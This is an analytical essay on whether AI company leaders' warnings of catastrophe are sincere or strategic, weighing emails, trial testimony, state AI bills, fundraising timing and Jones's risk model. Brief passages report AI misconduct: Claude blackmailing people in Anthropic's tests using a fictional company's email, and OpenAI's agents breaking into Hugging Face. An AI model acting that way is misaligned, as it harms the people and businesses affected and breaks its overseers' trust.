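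Kaplan had signed the Statement on AI Risk that spring, so he had publicly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He may have cut the stronger language because he had only a few pages, or because he thought senators would take a sober statement more seriously. The senators had asked about doomsday, and the account he gave them was milder than the one on Anthropic's website.

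## Whether the warnings are hype or strategy

Critics often say that AI companies gain from frightening people, but they have different gains in mind. Shendruk, for example, writes that "someone's benefiting from the hype" while the public worries less about present harms, who profits from them and who regulates AI. Each accusation needs its own test, because each implies different behaviour and evidence against one may support another.

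| Accusation: the warnings... | Who makes it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise a product's power | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Leaders warn mainly about what they sell |
| Invite rules that shut out rivals | Yann LeCun, David Sacks, Jensen Huang | Companies that warn also back costly, binding rules |
| Draw attention from present harms | Timnit Gebru, Bender, Shendruk | People who hear about extinction care less about fraud, bias and exploitation |
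| Win staff and reputation | Karen Hao, unnamed critics in Silicon Valley | Founders value their good name as a recruiting tool |

Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington and Hanna is a sociologist. Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender on the dangers of language models. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's adviser on AI when he made his accusation. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. Hao is a journalist who has written a history of OpenAI.

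### Warnings as advertising

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both help to sell AI, since both describe it as enormously powerful and inevitable. A customer might take a warning of catastrophe as evidence that AI can handle routine business tasks.

Critics who call the warnings hype can point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The warning may well have been sincere, but it also brought the company far more publicity than an ordinary release would have. OpenAI published the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

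The accusation fits warnings of extinction less well. Altman's 2015 essays and Legg's 2011 answer came before either man's company had a product to sell. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others. It is a sober paper on how AI systems might cause accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. The paper said researchers could study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, which someone starting a campaign of exaggeration would be unlikely to say.

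Leaders also tend to describe their current products as safe and place the danger in later ones. Altman told Fortune that GPT-6 Astra was not an existential threat. Someone using extinction as an advertisement would more naturally hint that the model on sale might be the dangerous one. (Amodei's warning that AI might be able to run an internet-conquering swarm within six to 12 months comes closer to that, because it suggests that his next products will be very capable.)

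Anthropic's customers are also an unlikely audience for such an advertisement. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The same report describes one of Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which Claude found the material for its blackmail in a fictional company's email. A business considering giving Claude access to its email is unlikely to be reassured by this. But Anthropic has continued to gain customers, so publishing such results evidently harms its business less than one might expect.

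### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI's founders also discussed the dangers of AI in private, where they had less reason to invent fears. Musk's 2024 lawsuit over the company's turn to profit made many of their messages public. In the earliest message in the online collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He therefore wanted someone other than Google to build it first. That November he proposed requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

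These emails are weaker evidence of Altman's sincerity than they look, because he might have written the same things without believing them. He wanted Musk's money and support, and he knew what Musk feared, because Musk had publicly compared AI to a demon.

The founders' quarrel of September 2017 is more convincing evidence, because two of them put their funding at risk. Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, whether under Hassabis, as Musk feared, or under Musk. In the same email he told Altman that he and Brockman couldn't fully trust Altman's judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly Altman's main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and wouldn't fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

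Sutskever and Brockman also had money at stake. Sutskever admitted in the email that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes private notes in which Brockman asked that month, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He worried that Musk's terms would ruin their freedom to choose and "the economics". The messages show that the two men were seriously afraid of what AGI might do, or of who might control it, and also hoped to get rich.

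### Staff and the moral high ground

The emails are the best evidence that a good cause helps a company recruit. Three days before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". But the opening of the announcement he was editing promised to benefit humanity and contained no warning of catastrophe, so he was recruiting with hope more than fear. When DeepMind tried to hire the new staff away, Altman reported that they felt great because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

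Brockman set out the strategy in a January 2018 email, where he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI had to try to remain a non-profit and work harder on safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He rejected safety work done only for appearances and apparently thought OpenAI would earn its moral reputation through its conduct.

In June 2015, Altman also suggested delaying a public letter on regulation that he had been planning until the laboratory was under way, partly because he expected more people to support it then. He could have believed the warning and still timed it to his advantage.

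Hao makes a broader version of the accusation in *Empire of AI* (2025). She thinks OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became an effective way to attract talented people and money. But the emails suggest that the mission had limits as a way to attract and keep people. OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 the day after its launch, and two years later Brockman wrote that pay was almost the only reason it was losing people.

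CBS News reported that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei, too, of overhyping the risks to improve Anthropic's reputation and business. He answered that outsiders can already verify some of what Anthropic says, and said of the rest, which depends on the future, that "we're calling it as best we can".

Warnings do seem to help with recruitment, but this is a poor reason to doubt them, because a company that is sincerely worried about AI will attract researchers who share that worry. Those researchers may leave if they decide that the company's conduct doesn't match its words, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did, so losing its reputation for sincerity can do the company serious harm.

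### The testimony and the verdict

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk told the jury that AI could make everyone prosperous "but it could also kill us all" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, 2026). He also said that Google's co-founder Larry Page hadn't cared enough about safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was not a trial on AI's safety risks. She also remarked that Musk was building a company in exactly the same field despite those risks (AP, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

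Altman described an equally high-minded purpose, saying that he and the other founders thought no single person should control AGI. He said he found it "hair-raising" when Musk suggested he might leave control of OpenAI to his own children (Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He defended the turn to profit as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios (2026), in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*).

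Testimony is more credible than an interview because lying under oath is a crime, but each man gave the account that helped his own case. The 2017 emails support Altman's claim that the founders worried about control, but not the idea that this was their only worry.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If she is right, Altman's word deserves less trust on any subject. But the alleged falsehood made a model seem to need less scrutiny, while in the hype debate leaders are accused of exaggerating the danger.

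The trial ended in May without a finding on anyone's sincerity. The jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, so it never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the non-profit mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge accepted the verdict. Musk called it "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

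### Warnings and the rules for rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. LeCun wrote on X in October 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He feared that frightened governments would ban open-source AI and leave a few companies in control. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. LeCun repeated the accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude for espionage, and told an alarmed US senator that he was "being played".

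In June 2025, Huang told reporters in Paris that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. In October, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

Amodei answered Huang on a podcast in July 2025, calling the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He was also angry at being called a doomer. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years, and he said this had taught him how urgent it is to solve such problems. This helps explain why he wants AI progress, but it doesn't answer the accusation about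 rules. Anthropic answered that accusation by pointing to his proposal for a national transparency standard that would also bind the company.

Nvidia in turn accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". The companies' positions on bills are a better test than these exchanges. In the table, pre-emption means a federal law or order that overrides state laws.

| Measure | Main effect | Who supported it | Who opposed it or sought to weaken it | Outcome |
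|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Safety plans for models costing over $100 million to train; liability for disasters | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after changes | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic had it weakened | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic | Meta lobbied against it; OpenAI wanted other regimes to count as compliance | Signed, September 2025 |
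| SB 813, California (2025) | Private bodies certify models; certified developers get some protection from lawsuits | No frontier developer prominently | No frontier developer prominently | Stalled in 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports for large developers | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had narrowed it | Anthropic's Jack Clark called an earlier version too broad; investors and trade groups fought it | Signed, December 2025 |
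| Federal pre-emption (2025) | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the version before Congress | Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft; OpenAI wanted pre-emption in some form | Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban | Senate removed the ban 99–1 in July; executive order against state laws in December |

OpenAI's record contradicts the prediction. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, which could have kept newcomers out. But the next year, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047, a binding law proposed in California, would slow innovation and that safety rules should come from the federal government. TIME reported that OpenAI had also lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. Google opposed SB 1047 too, although Hassabis had signed the Statement on AI Risk.

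In his first email to Musk, Altman wrote that their new laboratory, which became OpenAI, would "aggressively support all regulation". Someone can fear AI and still think a particular bill is bad, but a company that often calls for regulation but resists specific proposals invites suspicion.

The accusation that the warnings are a strategy to burden rivals with regulation fits Anthropic best, because it both warned and supported bills. But its response to SB 1047 is evidence against the accusation. Its first letter on the bill, in July 2024, asked for changes that would make it less burdensome for all developers, including removing a planned new agency and stopping the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. After the bill's author accepted many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

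SB 53 is also a poor tool for shutting out start-ups, because its main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cited this exemption in his reply to Sacks, and added that start-ups are among Anthropic's customers. The law can still favour Anthropic a little, because Anthropic had already published the kind of framework it requires, while some large competitors had more catching up to do.

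Sacks also gave Anthropic too much credit for the state laws. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 with the backing of several advocacy groups, and Anthropic cautiously supported it only near the end. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without Anthropic's endorsement.

LeCun had a better case about open-source models. SB 1047 could have made a developer liable for a disaster caused with a copy of its model that someone else had altered. Meta, which gave its models away, had more to fear from this than companies that kept theirs private. SB 53 created no such liability. Amodei calls the open-source question a "red herring" because, according to Lichtenberg, he thinks large language models are too opaque for open source to mean what it does for ordinary software. He may be right, but that doesn't address the worry that rules could leave a few companies in control.

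Export controls are the clearest case of Anthropic supporting a rule that holds back competitors. It wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese AI developers and cost Nvidia sales. Anthropic says it wants to protect America's lead and democratic values. It could sincerely hold that view and still benefit from the controls, just as Huang could sincerely oppose them while wanting to sell more chips.

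SB 813 is another useful test because it offered certified developers protection from lawsuits. One might expect a company trying to capture its regulators to campaign prominently for the bill, but none of the frontier developers did. They may simply have expected it to fail.

Most of the industry's lobbying in 2024 and 2025 sought fewer or weaker rules. This is also attempted regulatory capture by the usual definition, but warnings of extinction make such lobbying harder, because a senator who wants to regulate OpenAI can quote Altman. If company leaders were planning their speeches around this lobbying, most of them would likely have played down the risk, as Zuckerberg has.

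### Attention to present harms

In March 2023, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors responded to the open letter that called for a pause in training powerful AI. They wrote that its sensible recommendations were lost among "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary minds. They wanted attention on the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Shendruk gives newer examples of harm from a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents. In one, scammers used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

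This accusation doesn't require anyone to be lying. Gebru and her co-authors blamed longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. People driven by an ideology believe it, so anyone who agrees with Gebru should doubt that the warnings are a cynical sales pitch.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In a 2025 paper, they reported three experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

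The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which do have limited space and time. A committee that spends an hour on superintelligence has one less hour for fraud. But one law can address both catastrophic and everyday risks. Whistleblower protections, for instance, cover a researcher who finds that a model could help design a virus, and broader protections could also cover one who finds that it discriminates against job applicants.

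The leaders also sometimes talk about present harms. Altman talked about jobs when a senator asked for his biggest nightmare, and Amodei's best-known warning apart from his p(doom) is about unemployment. Critics can fairly say that the leaders talk less about data taken without permission, a harm their own companies are accused of causing.

### Amodei's charge that the industry lied

In September 2026 Amodei made nearly the opposite accusation, telling CBS News that the industry had "lied to people" for too long by hiding the risks of AI. According to a longer account of the interview in Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), he said companies had tried to present AI as positively as possible. He added that Anthropic never did this but "too much of the industry" did.

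Infobae noted that no head of a frontier laboratory had used the word "lied" about his own industry before. The charge is serious because lying means saying something you believe is false, but in the published interview he didn't name a company or a statement. The public record better supports a milder claim, that companies often leave out the risks, which can mislead people but isn't quite lying. Altman's three cheerful essays don't mention extinction, and neither does Alphabet's annual report.

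Anthropic also looks less exceptional by that milder standard. Kaplan described the danger to the Senate in gentler terms than Anthropic uses on its website, and the company's prospectus attributes the fear of catastrophe to unnamed people. It is fair for Amodei to exempt Anthropic if he means that the company has never denied the risks.

Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private broadly supports the charge. In the same post, quoted by NDTV Profit, he wrote that the builders' fear of AI "is not a marketing stunt". If he is right, executives have been understating their fear in public. The emails from OpenAI's early years are consistent with that, though they come from four founders of one company, and Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers had reasons to release the messages that helped their side.

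### Fundraising, launches and share sales

If leaders warn in order to make money, their tone should change when money is at stake, though it isn't clear whether they would sound more or less alarmed. A frightening product might excite investors, or investors might prefer to hear about revenue.

| Statement | Business at the time | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei gives 10% to 25%, October 2023 | Amazon had just agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Google did so later that month | Alarming |
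| Altman publishes *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion | Cheerful |
| Amodei gives 25%, September 2025 | Anthropic had raised $13 billion two weeks earlier | Alarming |
| Amodei asks the industry to slow down, September 2026 | Anthropic published its prospectus six weeks later | Alarming, with no figure |
| Anthropic publishes its prospectus, October 2026 | It was preparing to sell shares | Cautious |
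| Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | OpenAI was preparing to sell shares | Alarming |

Altman sounded optimistic during one large fundraising round but gave alarming warnings before a planned share sale. Amodei gave alarming warnings throughout, regardless of what his company was selling. The prospectus is the only clear case of language softened for investors, probably mainly because of securities law.

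Amodei's September statement seems especially ill-suited to attracting investors, who don't usually want a fast-growing company to slow down. He argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). A cynic could answer that a slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead, but that would explain Amodei's position better than it explains why Musk, whose company was behind, also said Amodei was right.

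The timing of a warning is a weak test of whether it is hype, because AI companies are nearly always raising money or releasing something. If a company does either every two months, about half of all days fall within two weeks of such an event. Critics will find a suspicious coincidence for almost any warning, and if they count both alarming and reassuring statements as ways to please investors, no pattern could prove them wrong.

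### How much an early warning should move a sceptic

A warning made before there is a product to sell is better evidence of sincerity than one made at a launch, because an insincere person has less reason to make it. Bayes' rule shows how much better:

new odds = old odds × P(warning, if sincere) / P(warning, if insincere)

A sceptic might give a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a particular AI leader sincerely thinks the danger is serious. The probabilities in this table are invented.

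| When the leader warns | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Sceptic's new belief that the leader is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a product launch | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| Before the product, while seeking backers | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Before the product, with nothing to gain | 50% | 10% | 56% |

The bottom row is the ideal case, and few founders fit it perfectly. Altman emailed Musk about starting an AI laboratory three months after his first essay on the danger. Legg answered the questionnaire while DeepMind was a young company that needed investors, some of whom were interested in superintelligence. Their warnings probably belong in the middle row. Legg's fit the bottom row better than Altman's, because he had already discussed the danger of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he helped found DeepMind.

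The calculation concerns only what the leader believes. To learn about AI itself, the sceptic has to estimate how much more likely such people would be to worry if a catastrophe were coming than if one were not. Intelligent people have sincerely feared many things that never happened, so suppose 60% of well-informed leaders would be sincerely worried if a catastrophe were coming, and 40% would be even if AI were going to be safe. A sceptic who started with a 1% estimate of catastrophe and became certain that one leader was sincere should then raise it only to about 1.5%.

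A sincere belief can be profitable without anyone planning it. Suppose ten out of a hundred researchers are frightened by AI. Investors want a company that takes safety seriously, so they fund one founded by one of the ten, and she becomes rich because of a belief she already held. After that, her income may make her slower to notice evidence that the danger is small, or that her own company adds to it. Sutskever and Brockman described something similar in 2017, when they admitted that the thought of future returns had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms.

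The accusers have interests too. Huang sells chips to companies that would buy fewer in a slowdown. LeCun worked for Meta when he first accused his rivals of regulatory capture, and strict rules might have restricted Meta's open models. If motives could settle the question, they would discredit both sides. Judging whether the warnings are right requires evidence about the risk itself.

Many people who share the leaders' concern have no AI company to promote. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Stuart Russell charged $5,000 an hour to testify for Musk's side, AP reported, but he had made the same arguments without that fee in his 2019 debate with LeCun. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, observe that many company heads agree with the pessimists that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any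 human attempt to control it. The heads differ mainly in expecting researchers to solve the control problem in time. (Two of the paper's four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.)

Academics can gain attention and grants from a frightening thesis, and many of them have influenced one another, so their agreement isn't fully independent. But Altman's licensing plans and Anthropic's share price can't explain why Hinton and Bengio are worried. Readers who ignore everyone with money in the industry still have to weigh Hinton's and Bengio's arguments about how very capable machines would behave against Bender's and Gebru's arguments.

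## Whether the leaders' conduct matches their stated beliefs

Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and he runs one of the companies most capable of causing one. Running the company doesn't show that he is insincere about that estimate, though many people conclude that it does. His reason for building AI depends on how much his company changes the risk, and a company could lower a risk that is still very high.

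### The argument for building anyway

Amodei makes the argument most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He reasons that many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so the danger depends on how they build it. A careful company can invent safety methods that others copy, attract people who value caution, and tell the public what it learns about the risks. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and argues that, if it works, the total risk is lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

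When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He also says that a leading company has more influence over the others, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without a careful company, and that company's safety work removes 4 percentage points. Whether the company lowers the risk overall then depends on how much it speeds up everyone else.

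| Effect of the faster race | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 points | 20 − 4 + 2 | 18% |
| Adds 6 points | 20 − 4 + 6 | 22% |

The founders are right to build in the first case, but in the second they make a catastrophe more likely while sincerely trying to prevent one. If they think the two cases are equally likely, they should expect to make no difference. The argument therefore depends on an estimate of the race effect accurate to within a couple of points, and nobody can measure it that precisely.

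There is some evidence that Anthropic has been a good influence on other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. In September 2026, within days of Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI promised to match it. But companies may copy a practice and then weaken it. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew.

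The best-known evidence that one AI company can make others move faster comes from OpenAI, whose founders also wanted to make AI safer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed to release their own chatbot. Anthropic's products put similar pressure on both companies, though it is hard to say how much more slowly they would have moved without that pressure.

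Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example without being in the lead. This last point may be the best objection to the strategy. If falling to second place cut the risk Anthropic removes through safety from 4 points to 3, and the risk it adds through racing from 6 to 2, the total risk in the second case would fall from 22% to 19%.

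### Why else someone might keep building

A leader might not believe the figure they state. People can repeat a number common among their colleagues without treating it as they would a one-in-five chance of a plane crash. But continuing to build AI is poor evidence of disbelief, since someone who sincerely accepted the argument above would do the same. Refusing every burdensome precaution that rivals hadn't already taken would be better evidence.

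He might also believe the figure but deceive himself about his own influence. Someone who becomes rich and famous if his company lowers the risk has a strong motive to conclude that it does, and in the example above an error of a few points is enough. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf's point holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because people with that much at stake shouldn't regulate themselves.

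Or Amodei might think the benefits justify the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Whether such benefits justify a 10% or 25% risk depends on how much people value becoming richer or living longer, compared with staying alive at all.

### How much risk Jones's model accepts

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, a society can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Both the growth and the danger stop when the society stops using AI.

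The society chooses the stopping time that gives the highest expected wellbeing, which is the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

Here ū sets the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. The society should stop when that ratio rises to the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they become less willing to gamble.

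| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. With γ = 2, which many economists find more realistic, it stops using AI after less than five years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, and the society shouldn't use AI at all in any of the three cases.

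A single gamble gives a similar result. If γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth is then worth a risk p only if (1 − p) × 7 > 6, so p must be below about 14%. On these assumptions, wealth alone could justify a risk at the bottom of Amodei's range but not at the top.

Jones finds that if AI also doubled life expectancy, people with γ = 2 would accept a roughly 25% to 30% risk of extinction, because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore believe the risk is 25% and still want to develop it. But the model mainly counts gains and losses to living people, so anyone who cares a lot about the generations that extinction would prevent should accept much less risk.

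In the model, society also chooses for itself. In reality a few companies choose, and their leaders get far more of the wealth than everyone else while facing the same risk. If γ = 2, a person with an average income who would become a hundred times richer should accept a risk of up to 14%, while a person with the same income who would become only twice as rich should refuse anything above 8%. These two people would disagree about whether to build at a 10% risk.

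This explanation works less well for people who are already rich. By the same formula, someone who starts with 50 times the average consumption should accept at most a 0.3% risk in exchange for unlimited further wealth. If billionaires build AI for private gain, money is a less likely motive than power, a place in history or a longer life.

### The first Claude and the 20% promise

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out, partly because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. Its leaders therefore took the race effect seriously enough to act on it.

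Anthropic probably gave up a great deal by delaying its chatbot, which might have been the first famous one. But the delay is evidence only of how much its leaders expected to give up. Almost nobody foresaw ChatGPT's success, including OpenAI, so the sacrifice would have looked much smaller in 2022 than it turned out to be. Anthropic was also a small research company with little experience of selling anything.

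Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 is better evidence, because by then everyone knew how valuable a lead was. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mythos is good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so the delay shows that he feared serious misuse, which is only one of the risks his percentages cover.

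OpenAI reportedly did not keep its best-known promise. When Sutskever and Leike announced their superalignment team in July 2023, they said that OpenAI would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the team's work over four years. Less than a year later, both had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Leike's complaint about computing power fits that account.

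The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total then grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the total. Breaking the promise is still evidence that the people who controlled the budget gave the problem less weight than the announcement implied. It is weak evidence of what Sutskever and Leike believed, because they made the promise but needed those people's approval to keep it.

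### The pledge to pause and the pauses of 2026

In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic promised to halt work that became too dangerous. In February 2026 it loosened this commitment, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), the company's explanation was that the political climate had turned from safety towards competitiveness and growth.

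The change is consistent with the argument for building. If a careful company without a lead stops, less careful ones continue, and the careful company loses its influence over them. But the original promise mattered most in that situation, because a company that is far ahead can pause without falling behind. Some people had counted on Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and they learned that it wouldn't. They learned much less about its leaders' estimate of the risk, since someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and someone who put it at 1% could both have made the change.

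That June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro proposed a system that would let governments and companies slow down together. They admitted it would be hard to enforce, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

Accidents soon led to pauses without any such system. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Business Today reported that Brockman separately said OpenAI had paused a quarter of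 its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

These pauses are real sacrifices, but most companies would stop work after their product had attacked another business, if only because of lawsuits and embarrassment. The pauses show that OpenAI's leaders thought they had a serious control problem, but they are consistent with almost any view about extinction. What OpenAI did afterwards is slightly stronger evidence of its leaders' beliefs. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run will be safe, before any large reinforcement-learning run expected to make a model much more capable. Older frameworks had concentrated on finished models. A company worried only about its reputation would have less reason to spend time on dangers that arise before anyone outside can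 use the model.

### Budgets, shares and bunkers

Spending on safety would be a good guide to what the leaders believe if outsiders could see it. In November 2025 CBS News reported that about 60 research teams at Anthropic were working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. A year later the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. These figures don't measure the share of Anthropic's computing power that goes to safety, and no frontier developer appears to publish an audited figure for that share. Some of the work would also pay for itself, since customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data.

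Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Both facts make simple greed a less likely explanation for their conduct, although Amodei would still keep a large fortune and neither man has given up control of his company. These facts don't indicate how likely either man thinks catastrophe is, because someone who puts the probability at 1% could be as generous as someone who puts it at 25%.

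The leaders' personal preparations for disaster are weak evidence of what they believe about AI risk. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California that he could fly to. An attack by AI was one of the disasters he mentioned. He later said that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Sutskever told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. A bunker could protect people from riots or a foreign attack, but it would be little use against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, so not having one wouldn't be evidence that a leader doubts the risk.

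### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back international work on the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The statement doesn't call for a slowdown yet.

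A copy of the list from the first day, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The signatories include Amodei, Clark, Kaplan, Pachocki, Leike, Hubinger, Nanda, Krakovna and Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some employees thought signing even this mild request could cause them trouble.

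OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In a statement printed in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development may become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it. With that wording, OpenAI could agree without changing anything it was doing. Signing required almost nothing of a chief executive, and a person who gave catastrophe a 1% chance could reasonably want tools for pacing AI to exist.

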